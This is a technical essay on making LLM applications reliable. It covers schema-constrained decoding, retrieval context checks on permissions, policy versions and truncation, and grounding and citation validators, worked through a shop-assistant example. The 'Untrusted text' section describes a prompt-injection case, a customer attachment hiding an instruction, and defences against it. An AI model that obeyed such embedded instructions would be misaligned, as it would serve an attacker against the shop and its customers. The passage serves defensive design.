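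Getting the ratios exactly right requires the total probability of all valid ways to finish a text. *GrammarRL* (2026) calls this generally impractical to compute, so most methods approximate it. According to *TreeCoder* (2025), one approach samples repeatedly under the mask and adjusts the token probabilities each time, another keeps a population of partial outputs and resamples among them, and a third repeatedly revises finished outputs. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) accepts some distortion to reduce computation.

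An easier remedy for the shop is to list the permitted categories in the prompt. That should move most of the probability onto valid phrases before the mask removes the invalid ones. The retry loop described earlier also works a bit like resampling, though its error messages change the prompt between attempts.

### Asking for JSON compared with enforcing it

If distortion were the main problem in practice, accuracy should fall when masking is turned on and the prompt stays the same. Several people measured this in 2026 and got very different results. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, compared plain text, a prompt that asks for JSON, and enforced JSON on 200 GSM8K problems. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, tested models small enough to run on a phone or laptop. Matveev (2026), in *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON*, had 21 models write four kinds of business record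 from data in the prompt. Chavan's tests of small models, in which masking fixed every schema error, also include content scores.

| Source | Model | Test | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verma | Qwen3-8B | 200 maths problems, five runs | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| Verma | gpt-oss-20b | Same | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Verma | Llama 3.1 8B | Same | 80.5% | 55.2% |
| Ray | Three models under 3B | 3,000 replies per method | 19.7% | 11.0% |
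| Ray | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 200 calendar requests | 91.5% | 48.0% |
| Chavan | Llama 3.2 1B | 14 tasks | 77.1% | 98.6% |
| Chavan | Qwen3-0.6B | 14 tasks | 87.1% | 94.3% |
| Matveev | Hermes 4 405B | Four records, ten runs | 92.5% | 35.0% |

In Verma's tests, enforcing the same schema on the same problems lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B. The schema probably left enough room for working, since Qwen scored high with it. The reason for Llama's much larger drop is unclear, and Verma advises measuring the exact model one plans to use. Such experiments are also easy to get wrong. Verma's first run misleadingly showed a drop of about 27 points for Qwen when JSON was requested, because he had left the model's thinking mode on in one condition and long reasoning hit the token limit before the answer appeared.

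In Ray's main test, forcing outputs to match a schema with only an answer field lowered the share of usable correct answers from 12.0% to 11.0%. The drop in overall accuracy was larger, from 19.7% to 11.0%, because the 19.7% includes correct answers inside JSON that software couldn't use. The kind of failure also changed, with the share of outputs that matched the schema but held a wrong answer rising from 49.5% to 88.9%.

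The calendar result is harder to explain. Every reply matched the schema with or without enforcement, yet accuracy nearly halved with it. In 102 of the 104 failures under enforcement, only the meeting's length was wrong, as when a request for 30 minutes became 180. Since the replies were already valid without enforcement, a correct mask with the same prompt should have had almost nothing to remove. A mask narrower than the schema could have caused the drop, for instance by allowing only one order of fields or one style of spacing, and so could a difference between the prompts. This is my guess, and it would be hard to prove from the published figures.

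Enforcement helped on Chavan's tasks, which mostly involve extracting and arranging information. The 1-billion-parameter Llama with a mask scored 98.6%, compared with 77.7% for the 3-billion-parameter version without one. His scoring was lenient on function calls, though, and one constrained model got full marks for an email whose body read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

Hermes 4 405B, the only very large model in the table, scored lower with enforcement but recovered to 100% after Matveev returned its errors for repair. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B improved from 0% without enforcement to 75% with it. Scores for most of the 21 models changed by ten points or less. With four test records and randomness switched off, ten runs add little independent evidence, so the Hermes figure is little more than a warning.

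The broadest comparison is *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026), which tested ten models on 500 competition maths problems, 198 graduate science questions and 500 logic puzzles, using JSON and three other formats. Across the six open models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and masking lowered it by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 showed it before any masking.

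That contradicts Verma, who found that requesting a format barely lowered accuracy, while enforcing it with a mask lowered it substantially. The results differ even for the same model. Requesting JSON raised Qwen3-8B's score by 4.2 points on Verma's school maths problems, but lowered it by 9.1 on the competition problems that Lee and colleagues used, where enforcement brought the total loss to 15.6. Harder problems need longer reasoning, which may give a format more to disrupt. Neither result seems safe to apply to a different task.

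Newer commercial models did better. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast lost no accuracy on average, with or without enforced JSON. GPT-5.4 nano also did well with enforced JSON, but its maths score fell by 59 points under an enforced XML grammar. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios, which is another hint that older findings exaggerate the problem.

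### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

People on both sides of the dispute recommend similar designs, in which the model reasons in plain text before the format is applied. Tam and colleagues found that converting a finished answer in a second step gave nearly the same accuracy as plain text for most models. Lee and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B's writing score dropped by 6.8 points when it wrote directly in LaTeX, a markup language for documents, but by only 0.5 points when it wrote freely and the text was converted afterwards. In Ray's small study of four models, accuracy was 40.7% with reasoning first and formatting afterwards, compared with 26.8% for a schema that allowed only the answer.

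A second call takes more time and money. Nguyen and colleagues report that it nearly doubles the number of tokens, whereas switching from free text to masked JSON within one reply added fewer than 15 tokens in their tests. Putting a reasoning field at the start of the schema is simpler still, and the mask barely restricts what the model writes there because almost any token is valid inside a JSON string. The reasoning field worked well for the stronger models but badly for Llama 3 8B.

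The shop needs very little of this for the order summary. If the damage description comes before the category, the model states the facts before it has to choose a category.

### Valid JSON with wrong values

Even a mask that doesn't lower accuracy leaves most content errors uncorrected. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models a source text, a question and a schema, then compared every value in the replies with a verified answer. The sources were 5,000 text records, 209 scanned documents and 115 meeting recordings, all supplied to the models as text. Schema compliance was close to perfect, but the best model got 83.0% of values right on text records, 67.2% on scanned documents and 23.7% on meeting transcripts.

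GPT-5.4, first on the overall leaderboard, matched the schema 99.3% of the time but got a whole record exactly right less than half the time. In one typical error, which a schema validator would not catch, someone's occupation was listed as "American country music artist" when the source supported only "country music artist".

The scoring is strict. "United States" counts as wrong where the expected value is "American", as do correct items in the wrong order, which may account for part of the very low transcript figure. The researchers also switched reasoning off wherever they could. They work for JigsawStack, use email addresses at interfaze.ai and rank a model called Interfaze-Beta sixth, so they have a commercial interest in the comparison. The benchmark is good evidence that valid output can be wrong, but it tests different decoding methods only in a small side experiment, so it is weak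 evidence about whether masking causes the errors.

Tool calls show the same gap between validity and correctness. Verma tested function calls with and without an enforced schema. The schema raised Qwen3-8B's share of valid calls from 84.5% to 100%, but its share of correct calls only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B already wrote valid calls every time without the schema, and enforcing it didn't improve their accuracy.

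### The experiment that would settle it

Most of the models in these tests have 32 billion parameters or fewer, or are a provider's small, cheap models. Researchers also usually turned reasoning off. A company using a large current model can't tell from this evidence whether enforcing a format will lower accuracy.

A useful experiment would run one large open-weight model on the same problems under five conditions: plain text, JSON requested with a reasoning field first, the same prompt with a mask, free reasoning with a mask on the answer only, and resampling until the output is valid. The model should be open because a provider's structured-output setting may change the prompt as well as the decoding. In every condition that uses JSON, the prompt should show the full schema, and the token limit should be high enough that no reply gets cut off. The experiment should report two scores, one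 counting only correct answers in usable JSON and the other counting any correct answer, because the choice of score changed Ray's result from a loss of almost nine points to a loss of one. By Commey's estimate, each condition would need several hundred cases.

Comparing plain-text answers with answers to a prompt that requests JSON would show how much the request lowers accuracy. Adding the mask to that same JSON prompt would show how much enforcement lowers it further. If resampling then clearly beat masking, the distortion in the kettle example would be a practical problem for large models too. If the two performed about equally well, grammar-aligned decoding would have little to fix on those tasks, and a developer could turn enforcement on without worrying much about accuracy.

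## Checks on the context before the model answers

The assistant quotes a 30-day returns window because the search returned last year's policy. A later check that compares the answer with the supplied documents will pass it, since that policy did allow 30 days. The shop has to catch this error while assembling the context, before the model starts its reply.

*In RAG We Trust?* (2026) shows how heavily a model can depend on the context it receives. The paper tested a model on questions about well-known subjects, with instructions to answer only from its context. The model answered 83.7% correctly with no context and a slightly different instruction, about six points better than with the passages the search had found. When given three true but off-topic passages, it declined to answer in all 147 runs. It followed its instruction perfectly, so it also accepted tampered passages.

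### Who may see the document

The shop's files contain supplier contracts and other customers' orders as well as public policies. Code should compare the user's rights with each document's access list before any text reaches the model.

*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) tested permission checks on an agent's stored memories. Search without these checks put forbidden items into 82% of 100,000 contexts. When the software checked permissions before ranking the results, none of 200,000 contexts contained a forbidden item. The search also found more of the evidence the user was entitled to see, presumably because forbidden items no longer took up places in the results.

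Many systems search first and filter out forbidden documents afterwards. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey, cites a test in which this approach exposed unauthorized text in 86.1% of queries. But *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* tested a filter after the search and found no leaks, so the order alone can't explain that figure. A late filter can be safe if it finishes before the model receives anything. It also needs the search to return extra results. If the search returns only five documents and all are forbidden, a permitted document ranked sixth never reaches the model.

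A fixed rule is better than a model for deciding which documents a user may access. The gate in *Privacy Conductor* (2026) checks the user's role and relationship to the document but doesn't use the text of the request, so clever wording can't change the result. *ARBITER* (2025) uses a model to filter by role and reached 85% accuracy on synthetic data, which is far too low to protect other customers' orders.

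*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) argues that the access rule has to cover everyone who will read the reply. If a staff member has the assistant draft an email to a customer, the customer's access rights count too. Wrong labels can also restrict access too much. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy risks, warns that employees can accidentally edit a document's tags and make it unavailable to the search.

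### Date and version

Many search systems turn the question and each passage into lists of numbers, then rank passages by how similar their lists are to the question's. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that if a policy changes from 30 days to 60, both versions are almost equally similar to the question. It cites a version-tracking system that answered 90% of test questions correctly, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval.

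*HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) measured the harm from outdated documents using facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. The search engine held both old and new versions of the articles. When it ignored dates, the top five results included an outdated document for 88% of questions and a current one for 87%. Penalizing older documents in the ranking reduced the share of questions with an outdated document to 50%, but it also reduced the share with a current one to 70%.

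In one test, Llama 3.1 70B received one current passage and two irrelevant ones. It answered 93.0% of questions correctly and 4.3% harmfully, meaning with false or misleading information. Adding one outdated passage lowered correct answers to 80.8% and raised harmful ones to 14.6%, even though every passage carried a date and the prompt told the model to prefer the newest. Sorting the passages from newest to oldest raised Llama's accuracy to 88.0%, but lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's from 53.7% to 40.8%. These are older models, and a current one may handle dates better. Still, a shop that can remove the old policy has no reason to rely on the model to ignore it.

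The shop knows when each of its policies took effect, so it can select the version in force on the date of purchase and doesn't need a ranking penalty. A customer who bought her kettle under last year's terms may still have 30 days to return it, and a filter that used today's date would remove the policy that applies to her.

### Duplicates, contradictions and source labels

Near-identical passages waste space, and a common remedy is maximal marginal relevance, or MMR. After the first passage, the software repeatedly picks the passage *i* with the highest value of

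$$\lambda\,\text{rel}(i) - (1-\lambda)\max_{j \in S}\text{sim}(i,j)$$

where rel is relevance to the question, sim is similarity between two passages, *S* is the set already chosen and $\lambda$ sets the balance, for example 0.7.

Removing duplicates can exclude the current version of a policy and keep an old one. Suppose the old version has a relevance of 0.90 and the software picks it first. The current version has a relevance of 0.88 but a similarity of 0.97 to the old one, so it scores 0.7 × 0.88 − 0.3 × 0.97 = 0.325. A shipping page with a relevance of 0.65 and a similarity of 0.30 scores 0.365 and is picked next. The shop should therefore select versions before it removes duplicates.

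Two current documents can still contradict each other, such as a policy page and a promotional page. Source labels can settle some of these conflicts if they show each passage's origin, owner, date and version, and the shop has decided that the policy page takes precedence. In *AuthorityBench* (2026), choosing documents by the authority of their source improved answers more than choosing them by relevance or usefulness. If the labels don't settle the conflict, a person has to correct one of the documents.

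### Untrusted text

*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out a limit of permission filters: a document that anyone may read can still carry an attacker's instructions. For example, a customer may attach a complaint letter that contains a hidden instruction, and a permission filter would let it through because she is allowed to see her own letter.

The shop can put attachments and retrieved passages in a marked block, separate from its own instructions, and tell the model to treat the block only as information. This lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, because everything still reaches the model through one channel. An authorization gate outside the model has to limit what injected text can make the assistant do.

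Leaving out text the task doesn't need also helps. In Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*, Ariel Assaraf, chief executive of the software company Coralogix, proposes that teams measure whether extra context improves task success and whether it increases successful injections, policy violations and unnecessary data access. They would then remove context that adds risk and little else. Assaraf is describing his own company's practice and gives no figures.

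### Length and truncation

A typical pipeline finds about 200 candidate passages and keeps the top five, according to *Covering the Unseen* (2026). This cut-off can remove the needed passage even though the search found it.

In *Recall Is Not Enough*, Bala (2026) measured such losses on questions that require facts from several documents. Among cases where the search had found every needed document, 27% no longer contained the answer's wording after the software packed the passages into a small space (160 tokens in the main tests). A few of these still contained the answer in other words. The model gave exactly the right answer in 50% of cases where the wording survived and 11% where it didn't. MMR barely improved on keeping the top-ranked text (0.410 against 0.400 on a word-overlap score). Compressing the passages did worse than either, at 0.326.

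A much larger context window should reduce how much text gets cut, but a cut in the wrong place could still keep a shop's rule that "You may return goods within 14 days" and drop the exceptions below it. Before each call, code can count the tokens, confirm that every selected passage is complete and log whatever it left out.

Filling a large context window can lower accuracy even when the model can retrieve the right evidence. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put irrelevant text between the evidence and the question. At 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite the evidence word for word for 970 of 1,000 exam questions, but its accuracy was 24.2% lower than with short inputs. Accuracy also fell when the filler was blank space. The effect varied among commercial models, and Gemini improved on school maths with 30,000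 blank tokens. GPT-4o's score on a long-context test rose by up to 4% when it was asked to recite the relevant evidence first, then answer from that shorter text.

Newer open-weight models still make things up in long contexts. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 35 of them at context lengths of 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens. At the shortest length, the best model fabricated 1.19% of its answers and the median model about 25%, and fabrication rates rose steeply with length. A refund question usually needs one policy and one order record, so the shop can keep its contexts well below these lengths.

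### Do the passages contain an answer?

A passage can be highly relevant to a question without containing the information needed to answer it. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question about which laboratory's room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage explaining what a 404 error means is closely related to the question but doesn't name the laboratory. Similarly, the shop's warranty page would score well for relevance to the water-damage question but wouldn't answer it.

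*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if some plausible answer to the question follows from the information in it. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to answer which country he lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the context adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient. Contradictory information makes a context insufficient.

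The definition doesn't require the answer to be true, so a system can apply it when nobody knows the right answer. For the same reason, last year's returns policy alone counts as sufficient for the returns question, so a sufficiency check can't replace the date check.

To automate the judgment, Joren and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a question, its passages and one worked example. They prompted it to list the smaller questions that an answer depends on, work through each, and return 1 for sufficient or 0 for insufficient. Its labels matched human labels on 93.0% of 115 difficult cases, and on 87.0% without the worked example. The shop should label a sample of its own, because the questions came from public datasets and, with only 115 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 93.0% figure runs from about 87% to 96%.

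They also used the hand-labelled cases to test how models answer:

| Model | Sufficient: right | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: right | Insufficient: declined | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

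On three larger question sets, leading models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly despite insufficient context. Joren and colleagues attribute most of these correct answers to knowledge from training, and some to lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. A strict filter would block them all, which would make a general assistant less useful, but the shop shouldn't rely on lucky guesses about its warranty.

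*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to a replication with newer models, though it tests the answering models and not a separate judge. The researchers gave 39 models each question twice, once with the key information and once with it altered so that the context no longer supported an answer. Gemma 4 31B answered 23.0% of the time when it should have declined, and declined 7.5% of the time when it should have answered. Qwen3.6-27B's figures were 27.9% and 6.4%. With its reasoning mode on, they were 56.6% and 2.1%. Reasoning increased unsupported answers in ten of the twelve Qwen models tested with and without it. The best model chose correctly both times for 74.7% of questions.

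These results seem to contradict *In RAG We Trust?*, where the model declined every question that came with off-topic passages. The passages probably explain the difference, since a model is more likely to answer from an almost complete document than from an irrelevant one. The shop's documents on water damage would be the almost complete kind.

A sufficiency judge will raise many false alarms if the search usually works. Suppose 900 of 1,000 questions have sufficient context and the judge is right 93% of the time on both kinds. It flags 93 of the 100 insufficient contexts and 63 of the sufficient ones, so about 40% of its flags are wrong. This matters less if the first response to a flag is another search. The judge in *S2G-RAG* (2026) lists what is missing, so the next search can look for something specific, such as "warranty terms for water damage". If that search also fails, an abstention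 rule determines whether the assistant should decline to answer.

### Telling a retrieval failure from a generation failure

Suppose 40 of 400 test questions about returns produce a wrong answer that quotes 30 days. Replaying those 40 with the current policy inserted by hand separates faults in the context from faults in generation, and doing it in stages also shows which context check would help. In this invented example, each row covers only the questions that are still wrong after the row above:

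| Context in the rerun | Answers that become right | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4 | Chance |
| Current policy added beside the old one | 14 | The current policy never reached the model |
| Old policy removed as well | 15 | The old policy misled the model |
| Current policy alone | 2 | Unrelated text got in the way |
| None of these | 5 | Generation |

The unchanged rerun shows how many answers vary by chance, and repeating every rerun several times makes the other counts more reliable. For the 14 in the second row, the trace shows whether the search missed the current policy or the packing step dropped it. The last five won't improve with better documents, so the shop should look at the instructions or the model. With a small model, many more may fall in that row. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) examined 2,588 failures in which models had the correct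 passage. For the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, 61% of failures were answers with no meaningful overlap with the passage, and 24% were refusals.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a method that needs fewer resources. It scores whether the retrieved passages contain the information needed to answer, and whether they support the answer given. A low first score indicates a retrieval failure, and a high first score with a low second indicates a generation failure. If both are high, a person checks the reference answer and the judge. The rule matched the planted cause in 91% of 600 simulated wrong answers. It would mislead the shop whenever both policies reached the model. The context would contain the right answer but also support the wrong one, so both scores would be high and someone would waste time looking for a mistake in the test.

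After adding a date filter, the shop should rerun all 400 questions, including the 360 it got right before. If the filter corrects 27 wrong answers but breaks nine right ones, the trace will show whether the filter removed a policy those nine customers needed. If all nine bought their goods before the policy changed, the shop should filter by purchase date.

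## Grounding checks and citation validators

Even when an assistant receives the right documents, it can tell a customer that sale items are refundable and cite the shipping page, which doesn't mention sale items. An invented policy reads as smoothly as a real one, so the customer can't spot the error from the wording. Engineers who favour testing content would therefore check each claim against the supplied documents before the customer sees it.

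Newer models still need grounding checks. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites a Vectara leaderboard that measures how often models add unsupported content when they summarize a document. In October 2026, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates between 6.5% and 19.2%, while GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%.

Human reviewers also miss many invented references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed 2,241 biology preprints with references that could not be matched in any database. Of the references estimated to be invented, 85.3% remained after journal review and publication.

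### How a grounding check works

Suppose the assistant replies, "You can return the kettle within 14 days. Sale items are refundable too, and we pay for the return label." A grounding check handles the reply in five steps:

1. It splits the reply into claims that make sense on their own. "Sale items are refundable too" becomes "The shop refunds sale items."
2. It pairs each claim with evidence, either the cited passage or, if there is no citation, the supplied passages that best match the claim.
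3. A model judges whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't mention it, often with a score between 0 and 1.
4. Code combines the scores, for instance by taking the lowest or by calculating the share of supported claims.
5. Code compares the result with a threshold. A reply that falls short triggers the response the shop has chosen, such as a retry.

Belikova and Rykov (2026) point out in *Mycelium* that the way a system splits an answer can change the verdict. For example, the documents might confirm the time limit and the receipt requirement in "The shop refunds sale items within 14 days if you have a receipt" but not cover sale items. The sentence fails if it is checked as a single claim. If it is split into three claims, two are supported, and the resulting score of 67% passes a 60% threshold. Using the lowest claim score instead would block the sentence either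 way. That seems the better rule for a shop, since one false promise is enough to start a dispute.

The third step needs precise instructions. A prompt in *Dr.Credit* (2026) tells the judge to preserve names, numbers, dates and conditions, and to accept a paraphrase but not a passage that only covers the same topic. *Dr.Credit* also tests several sources together, because a claim that a company launched in 2024 and raised $10 million may need one source for the date and another for the amount.

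### A prompt from 2023 and a validator from 2026

*NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) describes NVIDIA's toolkit of the same name, which includes an early grounding check that sends an LLM the retrieved evidence and the whole reply, without splitting it. The prompt instructs the LLM to answer yes or no to whether the reply is "grounded and entailed in the evidence", without relying on outside knowledge. If the answer is no, the application can decline to reply.

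To test the prompt, the researchers took questions and answers from MS MARCO, a public question-answering dataset, and had an LLM rewrite correct answers into similar ones that the evidence didn't support. On an equal mix of supported and unsupported answers, two GPT models of the time were right in 80% of cases. With a single verdict, the shop also can't tell which sentence was wrong. If seven claims are sound and one is invented, the application can only send or withhold all eight.

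Chen, Li and Wang (2026), in *MemFlow*, describe a cheaper design for small models that answer questions from long conversation histories. Its validator has three stages:

1. Code catches empty answers and explicit refusals and triggers another attempt.
2. Code passes answers of six words or fewer, bare numbers, and "yes" or "no" without checking them.
3. For everything else, a 1.7-billion-parameter model receives the question, the context and the answer, and replies yes or no.

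According to the researchers, the second stage saves money because short answers are usually right in this system. It would be dangerous for the shop, though, because an invented "Yes" to the water-damage question would go out unchecked. The shop's code could instead combine the question and answer into "The warranty covers water damage" and check that statement.

The third stage cuts the context to 6,000 characters, so the judge can miss evidence near the end of a long context. In a separate study, *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) warn that checking only the start of a passage can inflate the apparent rate of unsupported citations several-fold. They check the full passage with a sliding window instead.

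When MemFlow's validator rejects an answer, the system searches more thoroughly and tries again. It did so for 14.9% of 4,236 questions, and the validator used about a tenth of the system's tokens. Removing both the validator and the retries lowered accuracy from 52.4% to 44.7%. The drop is surprisingly large, since only 3.4% of questions ended with the retried answer. The system either kept the other rejected answers or replaced them with a fallback reply, which may explain the rest of the drop, but the experiment doesn't separate the validator's effect from that of the extra searching.

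### What detectors catch and what they reject

LLM-AggreFact is a large public test of grounding detectors, made up of eleven human-labelled collections of documents and claims. It scores detectors by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims they accept and the share of unsupported claims they catch. A detector that accepted every claim would score 50%. *HalluGuard* (2025) lists 77.4% for MiniCheck-7B, a small model trained for this task. About a year later, the best published average was 79.5%, and Hobbs and Hinson's own system matched it.

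The system scored about 60% on ExpertQA and 91% on another collection. Some of the errors may come from the tests, since *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) found wrong labels and ambiguous cases in similar benchmarks.

The average does not show how often a detector makes each type of error, flagging supported claims or missing unsupported ones. Hobbs and Hinson's system combines three models, two of which also judged every claim on their own. Each of those two accepted about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones. If 5% of the assistant's claims are unsupported, about three in four flags from a detector with these error rates are false alarms.

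The full system counts evidence against a claim only when two of its models agree. Compared with its strictest model alone, it accepted 2.7 percentage points more of the supported claims and caught 2.0 points fewer of the unsupported ones. Hobbs and Hinson work for the company behind the system, but they froze the system before the test and released its prediction for every claim.

Goo and colleagues tested five detectors on 208 scientific claims that people had paired with passages and labelled:

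| Detector | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's judge | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa | 25% | 97% |

The large differences between the detectors come mostly from where each one sets its threshold for counting a claim as supported. The three that give a continuous score all had an AUROC between 0.87 and 0.90. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random supported claim above a random unsupported one. The researchers chose AttrScore-3B because it took little compute to run.

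The choice of detector still affects the reported error rate. When Goo and colleagues ran the five detectors on the same answers from research agents, the share of citations flagged as unsupported ranged from about 3% to 18%. In pairwise comparisons of three of the detectors, one detector judged 60% to 80% of the citations flagged by the other to be supported. A vendor that claims "only 3% unsupported" should name its detector and threshold.

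Claude Opus 4.7, a newer general-purpose model, did much better in *HalluPeer* (2026), a test on 1,161 real peer reviews of scientific papers with 20 known hallucinations. It caught 17 of the 20 and wrongly flagged 0.3% of the sound reviews, or about three. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained for the task caught all 20 but wrongly flagged 22.1% of the sound reviews, so an editor would have had to read 272 reviews to find them. Because the test had only 20 hallucinations, the 95% confidence interval for Claude's catch rate is wide, from about 62% to 97%.

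### Unfamiliar errors and unfamiliar material

Detectors do far better on planted errors than on errors that models make on their own. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using F1, a score that combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are right. A trained detector scored 99.6% on HaluEval, where researchers had told a model to hallucinate, but only 66% to 69% on two collections of natural errors. NeMo's 80% also came from planted errors, so it may overstate performance on natural ones.

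Some methods that need little compute fail when the errors are natural. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) tested a detector that compares texts by the similarity of their embeddings, the lists of numbers that search systems use to represent text. When tuned to catch 95% of errors, it raised no false alarms on synthetic errors but flagged 87.7% of the sound answers in RAGTruth, a collection of answers from six models that includes natural errors. Similarity is a poor guide because an unsupported sentence about refunds, for example, uses much the same words as a supported one.

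Switching to a different answering model seems to hurt detection less. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, had a second model read the context, question and answer, and trained a simple classifier on the second model's internal activations. The classifier's AUROC was 0.88 to 0.89 on RAGTruth, and leaving one answering model out of the training data lowered it by only about 0.02. A company that rents its answering model could use this method because it doesn't require access to that model's internals.

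A detector's accuracy also depends on the kind of evidence it checks. The shop's assistant makes claims about policies, order records and tool results, for example that a refund went out on Tuesday. *Beyond Document Grounding* (2026) trained a detector on documents, code and tool output, and measured how well it marked the faulty words. The detector's F1 was 0.689 overall but 0.602 on answers from coding agents, where contexts are long and some errors are misunderstandings of what the user wanted.

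None of these figures predicts how well a detector would perform on the shop's traffic. Belikova and Rykov show that the same prediction can score from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the reference labels mark characters, words, entities or sentences. Having staff label a few hundred of the shop's own claims would be more informative than any leaderboard.

### Choosing the threshold

Those labelled claims can also set the threshold. Goo and colleagues use a method called split conformal calibration, which needs only a sample of claims that people have labelled unsupported. The detector scores all *n* of them, and code sorts the scores from lowest to highest. For a target catch rate of $1-\alpha$, the threshold is the score at position

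$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the check flags every claim that scores at or below it. With 99 unsupported examples and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th-lowest score. The extra 1 in the formula corrects for small samples. With 25 examples, the uncorrected 90% cut-off caught only 85% of new unsupported claims, while the corrected one caught 92%.

The guarantee holds only on average, and only if future errors resemble the calibration sample. Goo and colleagues first calibrated their threshold on easy errors, made by pairing a claim with an unrelated passage from the same paper. That threshold caught 90% of similar errors but only 37% of harder ones, in which the passage was on topic but didn't support the claim. Calibrating on hard examples restores the catch rate but also increases the number of supported claims that are flagged.

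The assistant's sale-items error is probably hard to detect, because a shipping page and a question about refunds have a lot in common. The shop should therefore build its sample from mistakes the assistant has made. Pairing claims with random pages would produce a threshold that only appears safe.

### False alarms across a whole answer

A low error rate per claim can still produce many false alarms per answer. If a check wrongly flags a supported claim with probability *f*, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags a fully supported answer of *n* claims is

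$$1-(1-f)^n$$

With a 3% false alarm rate and eight claims, that's 1 − 0.97⁸, or about 22%.

| False alarms per claim | 3 claims | 8 claims | 20 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 8% | 18% |
| 3% | 9% | 22% | 46% |
| 11% | 30% | 61% | 90% |

The last row uses the rate of the two models that Hobbs and Hinson tested alone. To flag no more than 5% of sound eight-claim answers, the shop would need a per-claim rate of about 0.6%. Real errors tend to cluster because one confusing passage can cause several wrong verdicts, and clustering lowers the share of sound answers flagged. If all eight verdicts failed together, a 3% rate per claim would also be 3% per answer.

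False alarms can also make a detector look better than it is. Suppose one of the eight claims in an answer is unsupported, and the detector catches 67% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 11% of supported ones. It would flag at least one claim in about 85% of such answers. But in 18% of all such answers it would flag only supported claims, and a test that scores whole answers would count those as successes. If the system deletes flagged claims and sends the rest, the user still reads the unsupported claim a third of the time.

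Repair has the same weakness. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the step that selects answers for repair missed 203 answers that people had marked as containing hallucinations, so they were not repaired.

The shop can reduce the problem by keeping answers short and checking only the claims that matter. For example, it doesn't need to check "I'm sorry your kettle arrived broken" against the returns policy.

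### Four levels of citation checking

A citation gives a check more to work with than a bare claim, because it names the evidence. A citation validator can test it at four levels:

| Level | Question | Method | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Is there such a source? | Lookup | A real page on another subject |
| Details | Do the title, author, date and version match the record? | Lookup and comparison | An accurate reference to the wrong page |
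| Quotation | Do the quoted words appear in the source? | Text search | A quotation that stops before the exception |
| Support | Does the passage support the claim? | Judgement | A faithful account of a false document |

The first three levels need only ordinary code, but it has to tolerate harmless differences. For example, it should standardize spaces, hyphens and quotation marks before searching for a quotation. References are harder to match. When Zhao and colleagues looked up 111 million scholarly references by title, 4.9% had no match on the first pass, mostly because the software had misread the title or the source wasn't an academic work. Cleaning up the text reduced that to 1.54%, before a final search of Google Scholar. A validator that stopped after the first pass would have flagged about one reference in twenty, most of them wrongly.

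A reference can still fail the first level even if its identifier leads to a real record. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a reference that had the exact title of a heart study but the identifier of an orthodontics paper. The validator therefore has to compare the title in the record with the title the model wrote.

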